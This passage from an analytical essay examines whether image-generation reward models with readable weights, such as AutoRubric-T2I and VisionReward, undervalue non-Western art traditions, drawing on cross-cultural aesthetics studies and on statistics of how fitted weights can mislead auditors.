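A claim of under-representation has to name the population whose ratings it relies on. Bao and colleagues had 23 Chinese and 23 Western students rate the beauty of 120 traditional paintings from 1 to 8. The Chinese students gave Chinese paintings an average of 5.18 and Western ones 4.72, while the Western students gave them 4.36 and 4.78. The pooled averages are 4.77 and 4.75, so a reward fitted to all the ratings would meet the standard of nearly equal scores but misrepresent both groups' preferences.

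All three standards conflict over the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". If two photographs differ only in how attractive the face is, the standard of equal scores for matched images, applied without regard to the prompt, would require a tie. Fidelity to the request favors the unattractive face. Agreement with a population's judgments may well favor the attractive one if the population is Mannering and colleagues' participants, who tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher even when asked to judge only image quality.

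Mannering and colleagues propose that attractiveness should affect the score only when the prompt specifies it. This seems a sensible way to order the first two standards, because the reward would follow the prompt on whatever it specifies and treat matched images equally on everything else. The proposal leaves out popular taste, and that omission is easier to defend for faces than for, say, colour schemes.

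### Four hard cases

A user asks for a Persian miniature, and the reward model gives the image a lower score because its flat perspective looks wrong. Persian miniaturists generally placed distant things higher on the page and did not use a vanishing point. Linear perspective is itself a convention, as Bao and colleagues point out, and does not reproduce exactly what people see. This is not strictly a style gap, because a picture in linear perspective would serve the prompt less well. The right test compares two miniatures, one faithful to the tradition and one with "corrected" perspective. If the corrected one scores higher, the reward fails on fidelity to the request and is also inaccurate about the tradition. Raters who don't know miniatures might still prefer the corrected version, so the relevant raters are people who do know them.

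Seo and colleagues found that when a prompt named no country, five generators made images very similar to those they made for the United States. The similarity score was 0.89, about the same as the score between images for China and Korea. Pictures of a bride and groom were nearly identical with and without the American label. A bride in a white dress and a bride in a red sari fit the prompt "a wedding" equally well, so a fair reward would give them the same score. This would not repair the generator, because a reward can only rank the images it receives, and these may all show white dresses. Even a tiny gap in scores can have a large effect. Suppose white dresses always score 0.05 higher than red saris and nothing else affects the score. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that people choose the white dress 51% of the time, but a program that keeps the highest-scoring image will choose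 it every time.

Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models favour an ugly image when the user requests one. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions to ask for faults, using the descriptions of bad ratings in VisionReward's guide. For each rewritten prompt, they compared an ordinary image with one made to be blurred, gloomy or otherwise unappealing. The same language model, whose verdicts agreed well with those of human judges, decided which image fitted the prompt better. PickScore gave that image the higher score in 85% of pairs, HPSv2.1 in 57% and HPSv3 in only 38%. BLIP, the model that ImageReward builds on, did so in 97% of pairs without any preference training, so the prompts were not too hard to interpret.

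Blur is arguably a defect more often than a style, but Guo and colleagues reply that artists also use it deliberately and that, of the qualities they varied, only clarity could count as technical. The result plainly goes against the request. It is less clear whether it also goes against the raters' taste, because the instructions for HPD v2 prioritized looks over fit to the prompt, and HPSv2.1 may have learned to do the same.

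A reward may score a style low because most people in every culture dislike it. Abstract painting comes close to being such a style in one comparison. Darda and Cross (2022), in *The role of expertise and culture in visual art appreciation*, had 45 Indian and 47 Western participants rate 35 paintings. Indian experts, Indian non-experts and Western non-experts all rated representational paintings above abstract ones, but Western experts did not. A reward that scores abstract art lower therefore matches the preferences of most of these people. It still treats the styles unequally, which is indefensible when a user asks for an abstract painting. When the prompt leaves the style open, a modest gap seems acceptable to me in a ranking meant for a general audience, but less so in a reward that trains a generator for everyone.

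### Do people everywhere like the same pictures?

A single reward for everyone is easier to justify if people largely agree about what looks good. Empirical aesthetics, the experimental study of such judgements, offers some support for this. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found high agreement on faces and natural landscapes. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), earlier studies found that people of different cultural backgrounds prefer symmetrical faces, and that landscapes with open views and water are generally well liked.

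Both groups of students in Bao and colleagues' experiment rated landscapes above scenes with people, by 1.20 points for Western paintings and 0.60 for Chinese ones. Both differences were larger than either group's preference for its own tradition, which was less than half a point. *Cross domain consistency of aesthetic preference-driven social behavior* describes a theory that an image's properties matter more than the viewer's culture, supported by comparisons of Chinese and Japanese viewers with German ones.

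There is also evidence against a strong preference for one's own tradition. Darda and Cross found no such preference for paintings, and both groups rated the Indian paintings higher. In dance, however, Western non-experts preferred ballet to the Indian classical form Bharatanatyam. The results may differ because participants recognised the origin of the dances more than 90% of the time, but the origin of the Indian paintings only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers had also chosen paintings of similar familiarity, which may have reduced the advantage that people's own art usually has.

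The case against a shared core rests mostly on how much people disagree about art. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women in Vienna rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, twice, a week apart. The repetition separates stable personal taste from careless ratings. If V(picture) is the variance due to some pictures being more popular than others, and V(person × picture) the variance due to particular people liking particular pictures, then

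private share = V(person × picture) / (V(person × picture) + V(picture))

For participants who rated by their own taste, this gives 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or 74%, for the paintings and 36% for the faces. The participants were mostly students at one university, so even the shared part may include tastes they learned from the same culture.

Other findings suggest that taste in art is partly learned. *Adolescents' cross-cultural aesthetic preferences are shaped by cultural background* (Wang and He, 2026) found that 400 Chinese and Western adolescents generally preferred art from their own tradition, though the preference was weaker in those who had seen more art from around the world. In *Who made the paintings*, Chinese participants preferred Chinese-style paintings to Western-style ones, including when AI had made both. Still, *Warm, lively, rough?* reports that people who knew more about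 art agreed with one another no more than other viewers did about the effects of artworks, although viewers in general agreed on a few contrasts, such as warm and cold or happy and sad.

Japanese and American ratings of facial attractiveness correlate, but *Cultural and Gender Influences on Facial Attractiveness* (Sano and Kawabata, 2025) found differences in the facial contours that people preferred. A reward could therefore match the broad agreement and still push faces towards one culture's ideal.

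On balance, the evidence supports the view that people share some taste in faces and landscapes, but much less in art. They agree most about subject matter, which the prompt usually decides, and least about style, which the prompt often leaves open. A developer who attributes a reward gap between two painting traditions to universal taste would need evidence from raters in both traditions.

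## Looking for cultural bias in published weights

A gap between two traditions would be easier to explain if its cause were visible in the reward model itself. In a paragraph on broader impact in their appendix, Kao and colleagues write that readable criteria help people diagnose and correct biases "directly from the weights". The only example they give there is "systematic under-weighting of culturally diverse aesthetics".

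No experiment in the paper tests this claim. The benchmarks measure agreement with human choices and fidelity to prompts, and Kao and colleagues report no results by culture. They also do not try the diagnosis on their own weights, although they print four tables of them. Just before the claim, they warn that the weights fit the training data and may not suit "highly stylized images", which include much of what an auditor of cultural bias would examine.

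Text researchers have had the same idea. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns preference data into written principles that people can inspect for bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a model that generates written descriptions of what a text reward model favours, such as friendly and validating phrasing. Its developers then rewrite rejected answers to show these biases and train a corrected reward model on them.

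### What the claim assumes

A diagnosis from the weights works only if the table lists everything that drives the reward. For a weighted sum this is true by construction, which is a real advantage over a single-score model such as HPSv3. (A quality without a criterion earns nothing, however, and the table can't show what is missing.)

Each criterion must also measure what it describes. A vision-language model scores the images, and it is instructed to answer "yes" if a criterion mentions specific elements that the prompt does not. Readers of the tables don't see this instruction. One table gives its largest weight to realistic lighting "as specified". When a prompt specifies no lighting, a scorer that follows the instruction answers "yes" for both images, so the criterion doesn't affect their ranking, although someone reading only the table would expect it to matter for every image.

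Comparing weights to find cultural bias only works if a larger weight means more influence on the ranking. A criterion's influence also depends on how much its scores differ between images.

Finally, to call a criterion under-weighted, the reader has to know what weight would be fair, and the tables don't provide one for comparison. The fair weight also depends on the standard of fairness. A weight for realistic lighting that matches a population's taste could be far too high for a reward meant to treat equally suitable styles alike. Kan and colleagues, whose RubricRM also prints its weights, warn against reading them as "objective standards" and recommend auditing the model on the kind of content it will judge. The kind of content matters because 39% of their training examples are labeled "realistic photography" and fewer than 6% are labeled "traditional art".

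### Four tables and no named tradition

Kao and colleagues print one table for each combination of two scorers and two datasets, but none for Gemini 3 Flash, their most accurate scorer.

| Scorer and dataset | Criteria | Sum of weights | Largest weight | Strongest protection for a requested style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HPDv3 | 19 | 10.7 | Realistic and sophisticated lighting, 1.52 | All specific descriptors, such as colour palette, 0.78 |
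| Qwen3-VL-8B, Pick-a-Pic | 22 | 9.8 | One unified subject when the prompt requests a phrase, 1.47 | Requested artists and mediums, 0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, HPDv3 | 15 | 11.7 | Detailed, realistic textures, 2.03 | Requested artist's style or genre, 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, Pick-a-Pic | 20 | 14.4 | True material texture of well-known objects, 1.84 | No generic effects in place of requested elements, 0.96 |

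None of the 76 criteria names a country, people, religion or regional art tradition, Western or otherwise. The most culturally specific object in them is the DeLorean, a sports car made famous by an American film, which is given as the example of a well-known object.

The word "cultural" occurs once, in a criterion with a weight of 0.35. It rewards images that avoid a generic or highly saturated look when the user has requested a "gritty or desaturated aesthetic" through a cultural reference. It does not help a user who wants the bright colours of Indian truck painting.

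A search for named cultures finds nothing, but that is weak evidence for or against bias. A list that names no cultures can treat them all well, or it can lower the scores of particular traditions through criteria about light, texture or composition. An auditor therefore has to guess from the wording which traditions each criterion might affect.

### Criteria that could lower a tradition's score

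The table below lists the criteria most likely to show cultural bias. Its third column uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give the chance that a person chooses an image that fully meets the criterion over one that fails it completely, assuming the two tie on everything else. The difference in reward then equals the criterion's weight. Real differences will usually be smaller.

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Largest effect | What might lose |
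|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed textures, such as skin pores and fabric weaves (32B, HPDv3) | 2.03 | 88% | Ink painting, woodblock prints |
| Realistic and sophisticated lighting (8B, HPDv3) | 1.52 | 82% | Painting without cast shadows |
| Coherent subject, not "chaotic or abstract compositions" (8B, HPDv3) | 1.32 | 79% | Abstract art, geometric ornament |
| Objects match their "prototypical appearance" (32B, HPDv3) | 0.93 | 72% | Local forms of dress, food and housing |
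| Editorial or cinematic production value (8B, Pick-a-Pic) | 0.78 | 69% | Plain or visibly handmade styles |
| "Traditional aesthetic standards" when a style leads to technical failure (8B, HPDv3) | 0.74 | 68% | Styles that look like failures to the scorer |
| Luminous watercolours, not opaque ones (32B, Pick-a-Pic) | 0.72 | 67% | Persian and Mughal miniatures |

The criterion about abstract compositions covers both chaotic images, which hardly anyone wants when the prompt requests a portrait, and abstraction, which is often deliberate. Because the two share a single weight, a reader can't tell whether the raters disliked abstract images or only botched ones. Even if they disliked abstraction, the weight might match a widespread taste, since Darda and Cross found that Indian participants and Western non-experts preferred representational paintings.

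The score for "prototypical appearance" depends on whose prototype the scorer uses. If its prototype of a wedding dress is white, a red sari loses reward. This is a reasonable worry because Seo and colleagues found that generators draw American-looking scenes by default, though they didn't test this scorer.

The phrase "traditional aesthetic standards" refers to conventional standards, not to traditional art. The full criterion favours these standards and high visual quality over a requested style when following that style would result in a technical failure. The scorer could wrongly treat flat perspective or rough brushwork as such a failure. The wording about production value contrasts an editorial or cinematic look with "a generic stock photo aesthetic". Both are photographic looks, so the text doesn't show how the scorer applies the criterion to a woodcut.

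The watercolour criterion is the most specific of the seven. It favours the transparent washes familiar from European watercolour and counts opacity as a defect. Persian and Mughal miniaturists worked in opaque watercolour. If a user requests such a miniature "in watercolour", an image that correctly shows opaque paint could therefore score lower than one with transparent washes.

Another criterion in the table for the small scorer and HPDv3 concerns historical accuracy. With a weight of 0.74, it prefers a coherent, sharp image that ignores "era-appropriate instructions" to a corrupted or low-resolution one that attempts them. This is sensible if the second image is unusable, but it also means that an image of a medieval Korean court with the wrong clothes can be preferred because it is sharper.

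### Rules that protect a requested style

Every table gives some weight to what the user asked for, but the amount varies. The imbalance is widest in the table for the large scorer and HPDv3, where realistic texture has nearly nine times the weight of the requested artist's style.

Suppose a prompt asks for a print in the style of Hokusai, the Japanese woodblock artist. Image A follows the style and scores 0.95 for style and 0.30 for texture. Image B is a glossy rendering with the two scores reversed. (All four scores are invented.) Style gives A a lead of 0.24 × 0.65 = 0.16, while texture gives B a lead of 2.03 × 0.65 = 1.32. If the other criteria made no difference, the predicted chance that a person chooses A would be 24%.

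In the table for the small scorer and HPDv3, two criteria conflict. One places visual quality above stylistic constraints and has a weight of 0.74, while the other places "specific aesthetic markers" above general technical quality and has a weight of 0.0009. The second weight may mean that the principle has almost no influence on this reward. The fit can also shrink a weight to almost nothing because other criteria overlap with it, and this table has several others about following the prompt.

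Kao and colleagues trained generators using the small scorer with each of its two tables, which provides a rough check on such readings. The Pick-a-Pic table looks more favorable to requested styles, since it explicitly rewards requested artists and mediums and has no criterion that places conventional standards above a requested style.

| Style score | Original generator | HPDv3 table | Pick-a-Pic table |
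|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF, short prompts | 70.0 | 77.3 | 70.0 |
| TIIF, long prompts | 63.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 87.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 91.7 | 90.7 | 93.5 |

On TIIF, the reward whose table looks worse for styles produced the larger gains. On UniGenBench++ it did slightly worse, as its table would suggest. Most of the TIIF style scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the category has very few prompts, so chance may explain much of the difference. Still, the results give no sign that someone could tell from the two tables which reward serves named styles better.

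### How far the tables agree

No criterion appears in the same words in two tables, but some themes recur. All four tables reward good lighting and convincing textures, and penalise visual errors such as mangled anatomy or stray lines. This overlap is not good evidence of a real taste for polished, realistic images, because the tables are not independent. Gemini wrote the criteria for all of them, and its instructions for the first round included judging clarity and "detail richness", with textures and lighting among the examples.

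Most of the criteria that look most culturally suspicious appear only once. Abstract compositions are mentioned only in the small scorer's table for HPDv3. In the large scorer's table for the same dataset, the nearest criterion rewards a subject that stands out clearly from its background, with a weight of 0.49. That could disadvantage a Chinese landscape with small figures in mist, but this is a different possible bias from the one suggested by the criterion on abstract compositions. Both tables come from the same collection of human choices, yet two auditors who each had only one of the tables could reach different diagnoses.

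Some criteria conflict. The small scorer's HPDv3 table includes a criterion that lets composition and atmosphere outweigh literal accuracy (0.76), while the large scorer's Pick-a-Pic table includes one that sharpness and lighting should not make up for an inaccurate subject (0.42). Differences between the raters may partly explain this, since HPDv3's raters were instructed to look beyond the match to the text, while Pick-a-Pic's users judged images generated from their own prompts. But the dataset can't be the whole explanation, because the large scorer's HPDv3 table has no criterion that trades accuracy for atmosphere.

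The small scorer's two tables share no criterion but are almost equally accurate on MMRB2, so predictive accuracy can't show which table better describes people's taste.

### What readable weights are good for

The tables give an auditor specific biases to test for. HPSv3 gives only a single score, so an auditor who has nothing else has little guidance on which traditions and visual qualities to examine. To test the watercolour criterion, for example, an auditor could write a prompt for a Mughal miniature in watercolour, prepare matched images in opaque and transparent paint, and compare their rewards. If the opaque version scores lower, the auditor can check how much of the difference comes from that criterion.

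A readable reward also takes little computing time to adjust. Kao and colleagues suggest keeping the criteria and fitting new weights to a small sample of choices from the relevant domain. For 256 pairs and 20 criteria, the scorer would answer 256 × 2 × 20 = 10,240 questions. The original search took one and a half to three hours on four GPUs to produce about 180,000 such answers. At that speed, the new scores would take five to ten minutes. The regression would take less than a minute. Finding raters who know the tradition would take far longer. The new weights could then reduce the reward for glossy lighting, but they couldn't add a missing criterion.

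*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested whether people can correct a readable model of their own preferences. In two preregistered experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the model had inferred, such as a liking for emotional depth, and could change them. For dilemmas, keeping or deleting statements improved predictions of a person's other choices by 4.5 percentage points, and adjusting the statements' strength improved predictions by 2.3 points. For films, adjusting strength improved predictions by 2.6 points, but keeping or deleting statements did not improve them.

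This is encouraging for readable criteria, but a description can convince people without being more accurate. The people who kept or deleted statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste, even though these predicted their choices no better. They were also checking statements about themselves, an advantage that an auditor lacks.

### Do people notice faults in transparent models?

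Experiments on this question predate image reward models with readable weights. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants also saw the model's coefficients, which are its weights.

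The important test used a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see that figure corrected the mistake less than people who saw no coefficients, the opposite of what one would expect. The exception was an experiment in which everyone wrote down an estimate before seeing the model. In the last experiment, a warning that the apartment was unusual removed the disadvantage. The researchers suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment.

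Yet the researchers had read the coefficients, seen that the model overvalued bathrooms, and designed the odd apartment to expose this. They say this would have been harder with a model they couldn't inspect. Visible weights thus helped the researchers look for a weakness, even though they hindered people who were judging one case after another. An auditor of a reward model is in the same position as the researchers, at least at the start. A developer who glances at the criterion scores to confirm that a ranking makes sense is more like the people judging cases.

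Cultural bias poses another difficulty because the tables don't list any culture. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied a comparable case with loan applications. They trained models to be biased against women, using either the applicant's gender or her university, since attending a women's college indirectly revealed her gender. Participants who saw how much each feature contributed noticed the unfairness when gender was listed, but not when only the university was. In both cases, these explanations made them more likely to accept the biased predictions.

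Participants became better at recognising the indirect bias when the researchers told them that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. In a table of image criteria, "cinematic production value" is an indirect marker, like the university. To tell whether it disadvantages a tradition, a reader would need to know how images from that tradition score on it, which the weights don't show.

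Readers also have trouble working out how much a weight matters. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) showed AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan the coefficients of logistic models with two inputs and asked how changing one input would affect the predicted probability. The 36 people whose answers they analysed could usually tell whether it would rise or fall, but when asked by how much, they mostly answered "don't know" or chose a wrong figure. When the researchers replaced each model with a straight-line approximation, most answers were correct.

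AutoRubric-T2I's weights are coefficients of the same type, and a table has up to 22. The criterion about coherent subjects has a weight of 1.32, which can raise an image's chance of being chosen from 50% to 79%, but only from 90% to 97%.

Auditors may also find it hard to work out from the weights what would have made an ink painting win, because they have to reason backwards from the output. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), 340 participants used weights, written rules or both to reason about models that rated wine or judged whether mushrooms were edible. They did worse when they had to find a change that would alter the output than when they predicted the output from given inputs.

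People can, however, find some of a model's weak spots. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a readable model of bicycle rentals that had deliberately been trained on too little data. The participants' own forecasts were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. Asked to pick out the ranges in which the model was least reliable, they were right 33% of the time, against 17% by chance. They missed the other two thirds despite having seen the true rental figures for 16 practice cases and having everyday knowledge of when people cycle. All of them saw the model's workings, so the study doesn't establish how much the explanations contributed. People looking for a gap between painting traditions would have no true figures to practise on.

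*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) says that people often discover biases by looking at what a model does rather than by analysing its workings. It gives the example of Twitter's photo-cropping tool, whose users noticed from the cropped pictures that it favoured white people over people of colour.

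## What a fitted weight measures

A reader can do the arithmetic correctly and still misread a table of weights, because the size of each fitted weight depends only partly on what the raters cared about. It also depends on the scorer, the other criteria, the number of pairs and the kinds of images in those pairs.

### Scores that hardly differ

A criterion's effect on how two images rank is its weight multiplied by the difference between their scores. Suppose realistic lighting has a weight of 1.5, but the scorer rates most images so similarly on it that a typical pair differs by only 0.05. Lighting then moves the reward by 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, which raises the chance that a person chooses the better-lit image from 50% to 52%. Suppose the requested style has a weight of 0.3, a fifth of lighting's, but a typical difference of 0.5. Style then moves the reward by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, twice as much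 as lighting, which raises the chance that a person chooses the image closer to that style from 50% to 54%.

Real scorers respond more strongly to some criteria than to others. In a study of rewards for written answers, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the scorer's average score for answers that meet a criterion and for answers that don't. With the open language model Mistral-7B as scorer and probabilities as scores, the gap averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across criteria. A criterion's effective coefficient is its weight times this gap, so equal weights don't give criteria equal influence.

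AutoRubric-T2I's L1 penalty also distorts the weights. A criterion with a typical difference of 0.5 needs a weight of 0.3 to move the reward by 0.15, while one with a typical difference of 0.05 needs a weight of 3 and incurs ten times the penalty. The fit therefore disfavors criteria on which the scorer gives uncertain, middling answers. Putting all criteria on a common scale before fitting would prevent this, but Kao and colleagues do not describe doing so.

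A reader can calculate a standardised effect by multiplying each weight by its criterion's spread, meaning the standard deviation of the score differences across pairs. *DSArena* (2026), which analyses people's choices between data analyses written by AI agents, standardises before fitting by dividing each feature's difference by its standard deviation over 2,038 comparisons. It doesn't subtract the mean, so two analyses with the same measurement still have a difference of zero. Readers can't calculate standardised effects from AutoRubric-T2I's published tables, because they give the weights without the spreads.

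Rescaling makes a reward easier to interpret but can make it less accurate. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every criterion the same gap, the reward ranked 71.7% of answer groups entirely correctly, down from 74.6%. This is partly because dividing a criterion's scores by a small gap also magnifies their errors.

A standardised effect is also an average over the dataset, so it can hide the cases that matter to an auditor of cultural bias. VisionReward's second-largest weight, 0.583, is for whether the image avoids being empty. The weight for whether it avoids being monotonous is 0.211. Suppose the two images differ on emptiness in 1% of pairs and on monotony in 30% (both figures are invented). The spreads are then 0.10 and 0.55, and the standardised effects are 0.06 and 0.12, which makes emptiness look less important. But a Chinese landscape that the scorer wrongly marks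 as empty loses the full 0.583, and its chance of being preferred to an otherwise equal image falls to 36%.

VisionReward's largest weight, 2.354 for the match to the prompt, is hard to compare with the others because VQAScore, which measures that match, normally gives a probability instead of a yes or no. A difference of 0.1 in that probability would change the reward by 0.24, about as much as a different answer on monotony would.

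### Criteria that overlap

Suppose the scorer gives the same difference for sharp detail and realistic lighting in every training pair. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 then predict the same choices. They also carry the same L1 penalty, since their sizes add up to 2. (A penalty on the squares of the weights would be 4, 2 and 4, so the even split would have the lowest penalty.) Because the three options tie on both predictions and L1 penalty, the result depends on how the software searches. Kao and colleagues fix their solver's random seed, which makes the result repeatable, but the choice among the three is still arbitrary.

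Exact ties are rare, but near ties can also hide which criterion the raters cared about. If the differences in lighting are always 5% larger than those in sharp detail, a weight of about 1.90 on lighting has the same effect as a weight of 2 on sharp detail, at a lower penalty. The fit therefore gives lighting all the weight and sharp detail none, although the raters may have cared only about sharp detail.

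This matters only when the reward is used to score images that are high in one quality and low in the other. A woodblock print might score 0.9 for sharp detail and 0.2 for realistic lighting, while a photograph might score 0.9 for both.

| Weight for sharp detail | Weight for realistic lighting | Print's reward minus photograph's | Chance that a person chooses the print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
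| 1 | 1 | −0.7 | 33% |
| 0 | 2 | −1.4 | 20% |

All three sets of weights fit the training pairs equally well, yet they give anything from no style gap to a very large one.

This kind of caution applies to the many zeros among VisionReward's published weights. Xu and colleagues list each question's weight next to the correlation between its answers and people's preferences. Of the 60 questions, 28 have a weight above zero, 27 have a weight of exactly zero, and the other 5 only determine whether other questions apply.

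| Question | Correlation with preference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image avoid being fragmented? | 0.288 | 0.115 |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.271 | 0.211 |
| Does the image avoid being hard to recognise? | 0.267 | 0.017 |
| Do the details avoid being very coarse? | 0.247 | 0 |
| Is the image not empty? | 0.205 | 0.583 |
| Are the lighting and shadows very beautiful? | −0.055 | 0 |

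People's preferences are more strongly related to coarse details than to emptiness, but the question about coarseness has a weight of zero and the one about emptiness has the second-largest weight. Other questions about detail and clarity presumably capture the same information as the coarseness question. The question about very beautiful lighting also has a weight of zero, but its answers have almost no relation to preference, and that relation is slightly negative. Someone who saw only the weights could not tell that the two zeros have different causes.

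It helps to add up the weights of related criteria, because together they can outweigh the criterion with the largest single weight. In AutoRubric-T2I's table for the small scorer and HPDv3, lighting has the largest single weight, 1.52, but five criteria about resolution and technical quality have weights of 1.05, 0.84, 0.39, 0.16 and 0.02, which sum to 2.46.

Grouping also matters when someone removes a criterion to test its effect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out criteria while training a language model, and for some datasets it treats similarly worded criteria as one block. If three criteria express the same requirement and training drops each independently with a probability of 20%, all three disappear together only 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% if training drops them as a block. An auditor who deletes one of AutoRubric-T2I's five criteria on technical quality and sees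 the same ranking learns little about how much technical quality matters, because the other four remain.

*MatrixReward* (2026), a reward for open-ended writing, accounts for the overlap between criteria by weighting each one according to how much its scores vary and how strongly they correlate with the others. Training with these weights gave an average score of 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 61.5 for weights based on variation alone.

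Grouping criteria by similar wording or by correlated scores does not show how the weights affect the woodblock print's reward. Grouping by wording misses criteria that sound unrelated but receive similar scores, such as depth and lighting. Grouping by correlation depends on the images, and in a dataset full of glossy digital art, sharpness and realistic lighting will look like one quality. A group's total weight may be reliable, but the print's reward depends on how that weight is divided among the criteria, which remains unknown.

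Overlapping criteria cause a different error when the weights are equal. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an example in which the less informative of two answers wins because its one recommendation meets three overlapping criteria. They have a language model judge, two criteria at a time, which matters more for the prompt, and the weights come from those judgments. Because the model never sees the answers, correlated scores can't shift weight from one criterion to another. But these weights reflect the language model's opinion of what matters, whereas fitted weights at least come from people's choices.

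### Penalties that appear as praise

Suppose raters dislike visible brushwork, and the best weight for a "visible brushwork" criterion is −0.8. A reward that allows only positive weights can't use that weight. But if the list also has "smooth, polished surfaces", and each image's score on that is 1 minus its brushwork score, a weight of +0.8 on polish predicts the same choices. With either criterion, an image with a brushwork score of 0.9 gets a reward 0.64 lower than one with a score of 0.1, and has a 35% chance of being chosen over it. The table of weights shows only that polish is rewarded, so the reader has to work out which artistic tradition is penalized.

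If the list has no criterion opposite to brushwork, the raters' dislike of brushwork either drops out of the reward or raises the weight of a related criterion, such as sharpness. If it drops out, the reward might be fairer to painting than the raters were.

Kao and colleagues tested how negative weights affect accuracy. They started from AutoRule, an earlier method that draws criteria from explanations of preferences and gives each criterion equal weight. They then fitted weights with the small Qwen scorer. The table shows the share of human choices that each version predicts, on MMRB2 and on test pairs from the dataset that supplied the criteria.

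| Weights | HPDv3 criteria, MMRB2 | HPDv3 criteria, HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic criteria, MMRB2 | Pick-a-Pic criteria, Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 59.1% | 62.8% | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Fitted, negative weights kept | 59.2% | 62.5% | 56.8% | 59.9% |
| Fitted, only positive weights kept | 60.1% | 63.4% | 58.2% | 60.4% |

Dropping the negative weights adds 0.9 and 1.4 points on MMRB2, or 9 and 14 of its 1,000 pairs. There are also gains on the much larger HPDv3 and Pick-a-Pic tests, so the improvement is probably real, though small. The predictions probably improve because many of the negative weights are noise from a small sample, and fixing the direction of the weights in advance makes the fit more stable. Kao and colleagues suggest that negative weights make the criteria difficult to interpret, but that can't explain the better predictions.

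The order of fitting and removing weights also matters. VisionReward's developers refitted after removing negative weights, but Kao and colleagues describe no further fit after the final selection. Suppose the regression gives sharpness a weight of +1.5 and heavy digital gloss a weight of −0.9, and a glossy image scores 0.5 higher than its rival on both. Its fitted advantage is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, which gives it a 57% chance of being preferred. If the gloss weight is removed without refitting, the advantage rises to 0.75 and the chance to 68%. The published weight for sharpness would then be higher than the raters' choices support.

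Lists of criteria also tend to reward what is present more than what is left out, even before anyone fits a weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria for written answers and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% its absence. If criteria for images are similar, deliberately leaving something out of a picture will seldom raise its score.

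One easy check is to reverse the wording of a suspicious criterion and fit the weights again. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, recommends something similar for ordinary regression, reversing any variable with a large negative weight and repeating the fit. He warns that if negative weights persist, one variable may be suppressing part of another's effect. The developer of an image reward model could include both "visible brushwork" and "smooth surfaces" among the candidate criteria and publish the negative weights along with the positive ones. An auditor would then see possible penalties directly, but would still not know whether a negative weight reflects the raters' dislike or a correction for overlapping criteria.

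### What 256 pairs allow

For a single criterion, and as long as the predicted chances are close to 50%, the standard error of a weight is roughly

standard error = 2 / (spread × √n)

where n is the number of pairs. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. With 256 pairs, √n is 16, and the uncertainty depends heavily on the spread.

| Spread of the score differences | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
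|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | weight ± 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | weight ± 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 2.50 | weight ± 4.9 |

Overlap between criteria widens these ranges. If a criterion's differences have a correlation of 0.9 with those of another, its weight's standard error is 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation. The formula is only a guide, because the L1 penalty pulls weights towards zero and makes them vary less. But it suggests that most of the published weights below 1, which AutoRubric-T2I's tables give to four decimal places, are not clearly different from zero. With the 44,000 pairs behind VisionReward, a spread of 0.5 in a criterion's differences gives a standard error of 0.02.

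The penalty is also a weak filter. At the strength Kao and colleagues use, a criterion considered on its own gets a positive weight if the chosen images score, on average, just 0.008 higher than the rejected ones. With a spread of 0.20, chance alone would produce that difference for about a quarter of criteria unrelated to the raters' choices, and about one in forty-four unrelated criteria would get a weight of 0.86 or more. Gemini writes the criteria to explain actual choices, so few will be wholly unrelated to them, but a large weight can still be due in large part to chance.

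An older rule of thumb points the same way. The psychologist Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, puts the requirement at 15 to 20 observations per variable before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones. AutoRubric-T2I keeps up to 20 criteria, which leaves about 13 pairs for each. The fit has more candidates than that, however. Scoring one criterion on 256 pairs takes 512 answers, so the search's 180,000 answers over ten rounds imply something like 35 candidates in each round and 7 pairs for each candidate. (Dawes's rule is for numerical outcomes, and a choice between two images carries less information.)

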